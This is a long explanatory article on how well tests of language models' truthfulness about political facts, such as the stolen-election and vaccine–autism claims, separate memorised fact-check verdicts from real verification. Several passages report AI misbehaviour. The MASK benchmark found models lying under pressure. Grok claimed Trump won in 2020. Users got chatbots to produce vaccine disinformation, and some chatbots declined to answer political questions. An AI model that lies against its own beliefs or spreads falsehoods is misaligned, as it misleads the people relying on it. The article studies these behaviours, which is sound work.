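# Heavily fact-checked claims as tests of language models' truthfulness on political facts

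## What a test of political truthfulness measures

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask chatbots that run on such models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether a senator's figure is right or a rumour about an election is true, and researchers test how often the answers are correct. Many of these tests rely on a few famous falsehoods, above all the claims that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen and that vaccines cause autism. Journalists, scientists and public bodies have rebutted both in a great many published texts. A model that calls either claim false may therefore be repeating a judgement from the text it learned from, and we may learn little from its answer about how it handles a claim that hardly anyone has written about.

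### Items, ground truth and scores

A test is a set of items, each of which pairs a claim or question with the answer that the test's makers count as correct, which researchers call the ground truth. The model answers each item, and a person or, more usually, another program compares its answer with the ground truth. In the simplest case, the score is the share of answers that match.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on about 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American website that rates political statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The claims came from the 24,611 in PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. Each model received the claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of the six ratings or answer that it lacked enough information.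 The ground truth was PolitiFact's own rating, so the test measures agreement with PolitiFact. If PolitiFact's rating is wrong, which is called a label error, a model that rates the claim correctly loses a point.

Seemingly minor design choices, such as the number of rating options, can change a model's score substantially. DeVerna and colleagues cite work by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were true and false. On the six-step scale, the share it got right ranged from 10% for claims rated "True" to 47% for those rated "Mostly true".

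### Training data and the knowledge cutoff

A language model learns from its training data, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model can be released long after its cutoff. *TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) lists a cutoff of October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. The training data may contain a great deal about older claims, but a model cannot have memorised anything about a rumour that first appeared after its cutoff.

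Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items, their answers, or facts that settle them. Xu and Yan estimate that it inflates scores on conventional fake-news tests by up to 23%. Political claims are especially prone to contamination because the claim and its rebuttal are usually on the public web well before a researcher turns them into a test item. One common precaution is to pick models older than the dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), for example, used two models that were finished before the EuroVerdict dataset came out in July 2025. This keeps the dataset file out of the training data, but the training data may still include articles on the same claims that were already online.

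A closed-book model has no web search or supplied documents and must rely on its training. A search-enabled model can read live web results first, and these may include the very fact-check that provides the ground truth. In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, web search brought only moderate gains. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's articles brought much larger ones. With them, GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of a possible 1, while the standard models had scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 closed-book. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, so for most claims the model needed only to find the matching summary and copy the rating. That may make a useful product, but it is weak evidence that a model can judge a political claim. Closed-book answers are open to the same doubt if the model memorised the verdicts in training, and this is harder to detect because nobody can look up which ones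 it memorised.

### Fact-checkers and ClaimReview

Most of these tests take their ground truth from fact-checking organisations, newsrooms or non-profit groups that select public claims, research them and publish a verdict. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026 for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that tracks the field. The number is falling slowly, as ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. Coverage by the remaining projects also declined in every topic category from the year before, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations.

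Many fact-checkers publish their verdicts in a shared format called ClaimReview, a short block of machine-readable code that an editor adds to the article. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* lists fields for a summary of the claim (ideally under 75 characters), a rating, and a link to the full article. Optional fields give the organisation that checked the claim, who made it and when. In Google's example, the fictional Square World Society claims that "The world is flat", and the rating is 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, with the label "False".

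The ClaimReview format dates from 2015. Fact-checkers have attached it to more than 250,000 articles, according to Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that houses the International Fact-Checking Network. In June 2025, Google announced that it would stop displaying the records in its search results (Google, 2025), but the format is open and still used elsewhere. *New Source of ClaimReview Markup for Data Commons Feed* (Shapiro and Baumgartner) describes a public feed where anyone can download the records in bulk.

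These records are very convenient for building a test because each one is almost a finished test item. But organisations use different rating scales, so someone has to decide whether "Mostly true in the specifics" counts as true. The records also cover only claims that a fact-checker thought worth an article, so every claim in the test had at least one verdict on the open web.

### What a correct answer can show

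Suppose a test includes the claim "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar", which PolitiFact rated false. A model that answers "false" scores a point, and it could have reached that answer in at least three ways.

A model may answer "false" because it was trained on PolitiFact's article, or a text that repeats it, and is reproducing a memorised verdict. Or it may have learned from some other source what share of slot-machine revenue the state receives, and worked out that the figure does not fit. That is verification, which means judging a claim from evidence or other knowledge, with no ready-made verdict on it. (Closed-book verification draws on memory too, but the model recalls facts about Connecticut and has to work out the verdict.) Or the model may have no information on the matter and answer "false" because neat round figures in political posts are so often wrong.

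That last habit deserves as much attention as memorisation. The slot-machine claim comes from *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), which kept the text of each claim fixed and changed only the profile of the person posting it. The paper tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 800 PolitiFact claims in October 2026. When the profile mentioned two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false, all seven leaned further towards "false". The six models that gave ratings from 0 to 100 shifted by between 1.3 and 7.0 points. A poster's record is relevant, because people who have posted falsehoods will probably post more of them. But it contains no information about slot machines, and counting right answers does not distinguish a guess based on that record from knowledge.

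A model can also be habitually cautious. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, working without outside evidence, answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of its claims, and contrasted this with the work of Hoes and colleagues, where ChatGPT 3.5 declined to give a verdict on only 1 to 8% of claims. The two sets of claims differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects how each model handles doubt more than how much it knows about politics. It will affect the score under almost any rule for counting abstentions.

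### Accuracy and honesty

So far "truthfulness" has meant accuracy, or whether the model's answer agrees with the facts. Accuracy differs from honesty, which is whether the model states what it believes. A person who sincerely gives the wrong unemployment rate is honest but inaccurate. A press officer who knows the right rate and publishes another is dishonest, even though their belief is accurate.

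In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for lying and inaccuracy separately. They count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different one. To find that belief, they ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions as a check. They also put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting publicity for a client whom the truth would embarrass. They record a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and an inaccuracy if its belief contradicts the ground truth. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, they classify the model as having "no belief" on that item and cannot record a lie.

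In the results, which cover models available in early 2025, GPT-4o held accurate beliefs on 78.6% of items and lied on 44.5%. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller and older model, was accurate on only 33.6% and lied on 21.5%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose steeply with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). This fall is partly because small models often have no stable belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left such cases out, the correlation between computing power and honesty weakened but stayed negative.

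Famous claims suit a test like this well. Ren and colleagues kept a scenario only if the falsehood in it was "widely recognized as incorrect", and they excluded ambiguous or newly discovered matters. A current model asked neutrally and repeatedly whether fraud decided the 2020 election will very likely answer no each time. If it then writes an article asserting the fraud as fact, the article clearly contradicts those answers. With an obscure claim about a county's road budget, the neutral answers may vary, and a false statement could be due to ignorance. Researchers still use the benchmark for this purpose. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity, without giving it new facts.

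So an honesty test needs claims on which the model's belief is settled before the test. These claims are less suitable for testing accuracy, because they are the ones on which the model is most likely to have memorised a verdict. A good result on famous claims is therefore not a reliable measure of how accurate the model is about politics in general.

### How the choice of items sets the score

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Imagine a model that answers 98% of famous claims correctly and 60% of obscure ones. If a share *w* of the items is famous, its expected score is

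98*w* + 60(1 − *w*).

If a model correctly answers 98% of questions about famous claims and 60% of those about obscure ones, it scores 88.2 + 6.0 = 94.2% on a test with 90 famous and 10 obscure items. On a population of questions that is 10% famous and 90% obscure, the same model scores 9.8 + 54.0 = 63.8%. If the questions are true-or-false, random guessing would get about 50% of the obscure ones right.

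The mix also makes improvement hard to see. Suppose a rival model equals this one on famous claims but reaches 80% on obscure ones. It scores 96.2% on the test, a lead of two points that most readers would ignore, but 81.8% on the reversed population, where it leads by eighteen points. Reporting the obscure items separately does not help when there are only ten of them, because a model whose true rate is 60% will quite often get eight right by luck.

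The balance between true and false items distorts scores in a similar way. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) used 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of claims that fact-checkers had examined. Of these, 1,735 were false, so a program that answered "false" to every claim would be right 67.9% of the time.

Such a program scores poorly on two other measures. The first is the acceptance rate on true claims, the share of true claims that a model calls true (papers often call it recall on supported claims). For the program, it is zero. The second, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 values for each answer category, so a rare category weighs as much as a common one. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Precision is the share of the model's answers in a category that are right, and recall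 is the share of the claims belonging in that category that the model finds. For the program, the category "false" has precision 0.679 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.81. The category "true" has an F1 of 0, so the program's macro-F1 is about 0.405.

| Way of answering the 2,554 claims | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Acceptance rate on true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 67.9% | 0.405 | 0% |
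| Tossing a fair coin (expected values) | 50% | 0.48 | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B, closed-book | 71.0% | 0.640 | 42.1% |

The coin has much lower accuracy than the program that always answers "false", but it rightly gets a higher macro-F1, since it accepts some true claims. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beats the program by only three points of accuracy. Its macro-F1 shows that it distinguishes true claims from false ones to some degree, yet it rejects more than half of the true claims. When Lu and Setiawan hid the names in the claims, its acceptance rate fell to 13%.

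These measures can detect a model that says "false" too readily, but not one that has memorised the verdicts on both true and false claims, because it will do well on all of them. Detecting memorisation requires test items for which the model has no verdict to recall or cannot easily recognise the claim. Researchers have rewritten known claims, swapped the parties in them, and used claims that appeared after the model's training cutoff, claims from local politics, and claims in languages other than English. The aim in each case is to find out how much of models' accuracy on famous political claims remains, and whether what remains comes from verification or from a tendency to call claims false.

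## How rebuttals of the stolen-election and vaccine–autism claims fill the training data

Rebuttal coverage is the amount of text in a model's training data that denies or corrects a claim. For many political claims, it is one fact-check or none. The claims that the 2020 election was stolen and that vaccines cause autism have far more, because courts, election officials, medical researchers and newsrooms have been rebutting them for years.

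### The 2020 election

Donald Trump and his allies filed more than 60 lawsuits over the 2020 result, and none of them changed the outcome in any state. Georgia counted its presidential votes three times, once by hand. In Wisconsin, the Trump campaign paid for recounts in two counties, which added 87 votes to Joe Biden's lead. Republicans in Arizona's state senate hired Cyber Ninjas to review the ballots of the state's largest county. The company's 2021 count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official tally and Trump 261 fewer. In December 2020, William Barr, then Trump's attorney general, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department had not found fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Each of these events produced official documents and news reports.

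Defamation suits produced a second wave of text. Dominion Voting Systems sued Fox News over broadcasts alleging that its voting machines had helped rig the election. A Delaware judge ruled before trial, in March 2023, that the statements about Dominion were false, and Fox settled the next month for $787.5 million. Newsmax, a smaller broadcaster, agreed in 2025 to pay Dominion $67 million. News reports on these settlements, published years after the election, had to explain what the broadcasters had said and that it was untrue.

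Trump prompts much of the newer coverage. He raised doubts about the 2020 election again in a televised address on 16 July 2026. In *Trump uses primetime address to the nation to once again raise doubts*, Price, Tucker and Binkley (2026) reported for the Associated Press that repeated audits and reviews, many of them run by Republicans, had found no significant fraud in 2020. That sentence links to five earlier AP reports, including ones on Wisconsin, Georgia, Nevada and Barr's statement. A longer Boston 25 News article, *Trump doubles down on US election attacks in his primetime speech*, contains almost exactly the same sentence, so a training corpus built from web pages may include it many times. Jacobson and Sherman (2026) published a new fact-check for PolitiFact on the day of the address, *Fact-checking Trump's address on China, 2020 election*.

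Reporters also put the verdict into sentences mainly about something else. NPR's *After years of false claims on elections, Trump alleges 'shocking vulnerabilities'* (2026), a short item on the same speech, puts the word "baselessly" just before the claim that the election was stolen. An article like this isn't a fact-check and has no ClaimReview record, but if used for training, it still presents the claim and the judgement together.

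### Vaccines and autism

The vaccine claim is much older. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of the children linked the onset of symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The journal retracted the paper in February 2010, after the British medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly in the research.

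By then epidemiologists had tested the idea on far larger groups. Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed 537,303 children born in Denmark and found that the risk of autistic disorder among vaccinated children was 0.92 times the risk among unvaccinated ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hviid and colleagues (2019) studied 657,461 Danish children and found a ratio of 0.93. A 2025 Danish study of about 1.2 million children found no increase in autism linked to the aluminium compounds in some vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, demanded that the journal retract that study, and the journal refused, according to IFLScience's *Under RFK Jr, CDC Turns Against Scientific Consensus On Autism And Vaccines*.

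The papers themselves are probably a small part of a model's training data. Health organisations restate the result for parents and tend to use the same wording. Vaccinate Your Family's *The Truth About Autism and Vaccines* (2025), a guide from an American charity, reports that 24% of US adults believe "the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism". PHCC's *Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism Messaging Guidance* (2025), whose title is itself a rebuttal, gives advice on how to write such material. The claim and its rebuttal also appear together in other languages. Observador's *Estudo conclui que quem usa IA para dicas de saúde* (2026), a Portuguese news item about a survey of American adults, ends by tracing the claim to Wakefield's study and adding that later research has refuted it.

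Official support for the claim that vaccines cause autism has also led to more rebuttals. After the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page in late 2025 to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, toxicologist Erica Larson sent the health department a formal complaint that answers the page statement by statement, starting with the study by Madsen and colleagues. When Kennedy discussed autism on CNN in August 2026, FactCheck.org responded with a long article, *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026).

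### From repeated text to a learned verdict

In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a model receives a passage and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model's internal values to make the actual continuation more probable. If the corpus has thousands of passages in which "the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is" continues with "false", "a myth" or "not supported by evidence", the model will, after enough adjustments, give those continuations a high probability. It can do this without any information about the evidence itself, such as Danish birth records.

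Rebuttals of these claims are also worded in many different ways. A model trained on court reports, parents' guides and passing remarks that call a claim false can usually produce that verdict however a user phrases the question. It can memorise the verdict without memorising a particular sentence, so a researcher who only rewords one of these claims may not remove the advantage of memorisation.

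Text that asserts a claim goes through the same process. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the assassination of John F. Kennedy as its example. Decades of books and forum posts have tied phrases such as "grassy knoll" to both the official investigation and many conspiracy theories, and pre-training has no step that separates the scholarship from the speculation. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may therefore switch between factual summary and conjecture on the subject.

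Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, partly to stop it producing harmful material. This training can strengthen a verdict the model has already learned, but developers rarely publish which claims it covers, so outsiders have to guess from the model's answers. FitzGerald and colleagues think developers probably gave explicit attention to the theories about the 9/11 attacks and Barack Obama's birth certificate, because both are old and highly politicised. The stolen-election and vaccine claims fit that description at least as well.

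*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) recommends that developers systematically collect known falsehoods from fact-checking organisations, label them clearly as false, and mix a small amount into later training. It also warns that training on health falsehoods will not protect a model against political ones. If a developer took the falsehoods from the archives that researchers use for test items, the model would score well on the test because it had trained on the answers.

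Current models' answers are consistent with recall. In Opper's *Trump was right the election was rigged*, a demonstration by a software company, all four models reject the claim. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cites the courts, the audits, the 60-odd lawsuits and Barr's statement, much the same list that news reports have repeated since 2020. But a person who had studied the evidence carefully would give the same list, so we can't tell from the answer whether the model verified anything.

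### Counting rebuttals in an open corpus

Researchers who have a model's training text can directly measure how many rebuttals of these claims it contains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not release theirs, but several open corpora exist. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which its creators used to train a small model.

The first step is to search for phrases. *Infini-gram* (2024) presents an engine that can look up a phrase of any length in a corpus of a trillion tokens or more. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of "the election was stolen" are next to one another in the list. The engine finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the search range, then computes the count from their positions.

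That count includes both rebuttals and other documents, because the sentence "Judges found no evidence that the election was stolen" contains the same phrase as a campaign leaflet making the claim. Somebody has to read the surrounding text and decide whether each document asserts the claim, rebuts it or merely reports that someone made it. There are too many documents to read them all, so researchers have to use a sample. Suppose the search returns 50,000 documents and a researcher reads 400 at random, of which 240, or 60%, are rebuttals. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400), or about 0.024. The estimate is then 30,000 rebuttals, with a 95% interval of roughly 27,600 to 32,400.

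The interval covers only sampling error. The choice of search phrases probably matters more, because a search for "the election was stolen" misses a rebuttal that uses only the phrase "unfounded fraud allegations". Copies of the same wire story also inflate the total, unless the corpus makers have removed duplicates.

A different tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), takes a model's output and retrieves the training documents that share long word-for-word stretches with it. This could show that a model's answer on the 2020 election repeats a phrase from a particular news report, but the method fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For stretches longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure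 of how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each renamed variable broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share. OLMoTrace would presumably miss the source of a paraphrased verdict for the same reason, so a failure to find a source is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out.

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) covers twelve disputed medical claims, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. For each one, it estimates how many documents in three open corpora support the claim and what share of the documents they make up. The last column below divides the number of supporting documents by that share.

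| Corpus | Share supporting the vaccine–autism claim | Supporting documents | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 31% | 46,000 | about 148,000 |
| RedPajama | 25% | 19,000 | about 76,000 |
| C4 | 44% | 700 | about 1,600 |

Dolma therefore contains roughly 102,000 documents on the subject that do not support the claim, more than twice the number that do. Some of these will be neutral reports, since the published figures separate out only the supporting documents. The other claims still get far less coverage. The same calculation gives about 500 documents in total on magnet therapy for arthritis, two thirds of which support it.

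It is less expected that Dolma also has more documents supporting the vaccine–autism claim than supporting any of the other eleven claims, and the same is true of the other two corpora. Training on this text exposes a model to tens of thousands of sincere assertions of the false claim. If the model still answers correctly, that could be because rebuttals outnumber assertions, because later training favoured the medical consensus, or because it has learned to give more weight to text that resembles a journal or a health agency than to text that resembles a forum post. The last of these would be a more general skill than remembering a verdict, but document counts alone can't show which explanation is correct.

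No one appears to have published a comparable count for the stolen-election claim. C4 cannot be used for one because its text dates from April 2019, before the 2020 election. The same method would work on Dolma, but sorting the hits would be harder because so many political articles quote the claim at length before dismissing it.

### Old and recent conspiracy claims put to the same chatbots

If rebuttal coverage drives correct answers, chatbots should do better on old, much-debunked claims than on recent ones. FitzGerald and colleagues designed an audit that included both old and recent claims. Five were theories people had discussed online for at least 15 years: that aircraft spray harmful chemicals, that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy, that 9/11 was an inside job, that Obama was born in Kenya, and that there is a plot to replace white populations. Four came from the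 news of late 2024: that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that the July attempt on Trump's life was staged, and that Trump's side rigged the 2024 election. The audit did not include the claims that the 2020 election was stolen or that vaccines cause autism.

Between 30 October and 16 December 2024, researchers asked seven chatbots 5 to 15 scripted questions about each conspiracy theory in their study. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT, two of Grok, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity. The questions imitated those of a casually curious user. Some were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The team coded each answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts, stayed non-committal, or presented the theory and the official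 account on equal terms.

A theory's age was a poor predictor of how firmly chatbots rebutted it. They countered the theories about 9/11, Obama's birth and aircraft spraying firmly and with reliable sources, as the coverage explanation predicts, but they were just as firm about a Hurricane Milton theory that was only weeks old. On the Kennedy assassination, the oldest subject, they were largely non-committal and encouraged the user to look further, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to unresolved questions about the killing. They pushed back noticeably less on the claims that Trump staged the attempt on his life or rigged the 2024 election. Leading questions drew a factual rebuttal in 78% of cases, compared with 73% for neutral ones.

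The hurricane result has several possible explanations. The theory resembles the older one about aircraft spraying, so a model might repeat the verdict on that theory, or it might draw on the fact that nobody can steer a hurricane, which would be verification. Some of the chatbots could also search the web and may have found fresh fact-checks. The Haitian claim complicates the comparison too, because Trump had repeated it in a presidential debate in September 2024 and fact-checkers had rebutted it within days, so even a recent claim can already be heavily rebutted. Gemini answered 36 questions, most often on political topics, with a stock reply declining to discuss the subject, which is better evidence of Google's caution than of what the model had learned. The human coders agreed only moderately on which answers were non-committal, so small differences on that feature deserve little weight.

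An audit of health answers fits the coverage explanation better. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) summarises a study in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put ten questions on each of five subjects to five chatbots in February 2025. Two experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers to be problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines, with fewer problematic answers than an even spread across subjects would give (a z-score of −2.57), followed by cancer (−2.12). They did worst on nutrition (+4.35) and athletic performance (+3.74), where there is less public debunking. But the science on diet is also less settled than the science on vaccines, and that alone could explain the poor answers on nutrition.

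### Wrong and missing answers on the famous claims

Heavy coverage doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Claridge (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* that Grok told an X user in November 2025 that it believed Trump had won the 2020 election. Four months earlier, according to Czopek (2025) of PolitiFact, xAI had changed Grok's standing instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Nobody has shown that the instruction caused the answer. By July 2026, Grok was again rejecting the stolen-election claim, even when a conservative commentator demanded that it call the election stolen (Raw Story, *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump*, 2026).

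Users can also cause the error on purpose. FitzGerald and colleagues cite Modi and colleagues (2025), who got many of the major chatbots to generate health disinformation, including a supposed link between vaccines and autism. A model can do this even when it has learned that the claim is false, so the error is closer to the dishonesty that Ren and colleagues measured than to ignorance.

The most recent case is the chatbot on America.gov, a US government site that the White House launched on 29 September 2026. That day, the chatbot answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the 2020 outcome. Asked the same question a day later, it replied that it did not comment on past elections (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*). It still corrected Trump's claim about record inflation. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in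 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users still got answers on 30 September while others got refusals. Retraining a model overnight is unlikely, so a new instruction or filter is the more plausible cause, although the White House did not say whether it had changed anything.

An operator's choice of sources can matter as much as a filter. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics, and it got some right and some wrong. The chatbot is advertised as using only official government sources, and its health answers cite the CDC, whose page on vaccines and autism now disputes the usual verdict that vaccines do not cause autism. Even a model that had memorised that verdict from a hundred thousand documents could fail to give it if its operators told it to rely on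 the CDC page.

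## Whether an existing PolitiFact verdict predicts a correct answer

Many texts deny that vaccines cause autism, but plenty of the claims in PolitiFact's archive have had one fact-check and little other attention. If one published verdict were enough for a model to learn the answer, models would do well across the whole archive. We can check this with the study of 15 models by DeVerna and colleagues, although they set out to test whether chatbots can do a fact-checker's job.

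### Closed-book scores across the archive

DeVerna and colleagues tested the cheaper models on 12,306 claims, a random half of those from each year of the archive. They tested the more expensive models, which reason at length before answering or search the web, on half of that sample. After excluding claims on which any model returned an error, they could compare all 15 models on the same 6,137 claims. The study appeared in July 2026 in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

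The claims in the archive range from a congresswoman's statement that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 "cost our economy billions of dollars each", which PolitiFact rated "True", to a Facebook rumour that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, which it rated "False".

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Closed-book macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with web search | Macro-F1 with six summaries |
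|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "False" | 31.5% | 0.08 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 42% | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |

The first row shows a program that rates every claim "False". It is right 31.5% of the time because PolitiFact gave that rating to 1,931 of the 6,137 claims. GPT-4o matched fewer ratings than this program, but its macro-F1 is much higher, so it can tell the ratings apart to some degree. The best closed-book model, OpenAI's o1, matched 42%. Some of those matches will have come from guessing or from working the answer out, so 42% is an upper limit on how often o1 recalled and repeated the exact rating.

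Reasoning made little difference. Longer reasoning may help a model combine facts, but it does not add facts that the model lacks. Macro-F1 was 0.12 higher for o1 than for GPT-4o and 0.06 higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek's standard model, but o3-mini gained only 0.01 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 0.03. DeVerna and colleagues report an average gain of 0.06, but they average only the models that improved. Including Gemini lowers the average to about 0.04.

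Scores were also fairly stable across the years in which PolitiFact published its fact-checks. Other websites have had more than fifteen years to copy or cite a verdict from 2008, but that extra time does not seem to have helped the models much.

### What web search and summaries added

Web search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. With search, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers and cited PolitiFact more than any other source. Gemini's search versions did worse than the same models without search. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the reasoning version gave none.

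This suggests that search helped the GPT models largely by finding the verdict. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) tested several Llama models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims, using web results that excluded well-known US fact-checking sites and any result containing a word such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". On a five-step scale, these results raised the macro-F1 of the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.31 to only 0.35. The comparison with GPT-4o is imperfect, since the models differ and Llama received only short snippets from ten search results, but the gain of 0.04 without fact-checks is much smaller than the gain of 0.50 with them.

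The cited sources also leaned left, even after DeVerna and colleagues removed PolitiFact from the count. But nearly 99% of the cited sources were generally credible on the scale of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. The percentage gain depends heavily on a model's starting score. The largest was 351%, for Llama 3.2 11B (from 0.15 to 0.66), and the smallest was 21%, for GPT-4o with search (from 0.76 to 0.92). The right summary, which stated the verdict, was among the first six retrieved for 98% of claims.

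So most of these models could copy a verdict they were given, but could not produce it unaided for most claims. All the verdicts were on the open web, and the models' developers had probably collected many of them for training, but one or a few exposures were evidently not enough for a model to reproduce a verdict when asked. A claim that is merely in a fact-checking database is therefore very different from one that has been heavily rebutted. A researcher who takes items from PolitiFact's archive can't assume that a model has memorised their verdicts, but can't rule it out for any particular item either.

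An early test by PolitiFact shows the same contrast on a very small scale. Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, tested the free version of ChatGPT on 40 claims the site had rated, and it matched PolitiFact's rating half of the time. It "thoroughly debunked" several claims of fraud in the 2020 election, but failed to identify a decade-old law that kept whole milk out of schools.

### Whether six ratings are too many

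The scores may also be low because a model can correctly identify a claim as wrong but rate it "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire", a rating that differs only in calling the claim ridiculous. Fact-checkers sometimes disagree about neighbouring ratings too. Even with search and summaries, GPT-4o gave only 64% of PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" claims that rating, and it appears to have rated most of the others "False".

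The number of possible ratings clearly affects accuracy. Quelle and Bovet (2024), whom DeVerna and colleagues cite, found accuracies between 0 and 86% for individual ratings on the six-step scale, although true/false tests from the same period had shown respectable overall accuracy. Sahitaj and colleagues measured the effect directly by merging the ratings of the same claims into five, three and two groups. The last column of the table below gives the results for ModernBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on PolitiFact's verdicts and gave only the wording of each claim.

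| Number of ratings | Always the commonest rating | Llama 3.3 70B, closed-book | ModernBERT, wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 29.3% | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| Three | 47.3% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Two | 52.7% | 70.7% | 66.6% |

Llama's lead over the fixed answer grows from 6 points with five ratings to 18 with two, so the number of ratings does explain part of the poor performance on fine scales. But even with two ratings, Llama got 29% of the claims wrong and was only four points ahead of ModernBERT, which had no evidence and probably little relevant knowledge. Much of Llama's lead over the fixed answer might therefore come from cues in the wording, such as the tone of a viral rumour. Llama had the advantage of seeing the speaker's name and the setting, while ModernBERT had thousands of labelled examples to learn from.

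Abstention complicates the true/false results. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, asked five models to judge 61,514 claims in 30 languages as true or false, or to answer "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. That accuracy must refer only to the claims it judged, so it was right on about 42% of the whole set (0.570 × 0.733). Llama 3.1 8B was right on 63.8% of the claims it judged but abstained on only 10.4%, so it was right on about 57% of the whole set. The 73.3% measures how reliable GPT-4o's verdicts are, but the 42% is more relevant to whether a published verdict leads to a correct answer, because a model that abstains has not given one.

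Abstention could also account for some of the low scores in the study by DeVerna and colleagues. Their breakdown of "Not enough information" answers covers only the runs with summaries, where models typically gave that answer on fewer than 10% of claims. The rate nearly doubled for "Pants on Fire" claims, for which the system retrieved the right summary less often. In the closed-book runs, GPT-4o's average precision (0.41) was well above its average recall (0.25). Frequent abstention would produce such a gap, because it lowers recall without changing precision, but so would overusing one or two ratings. Llama 3.2 3B overused "Mostly false", rating 78% of the claims in that category correctly but almost none of the "True" ones.

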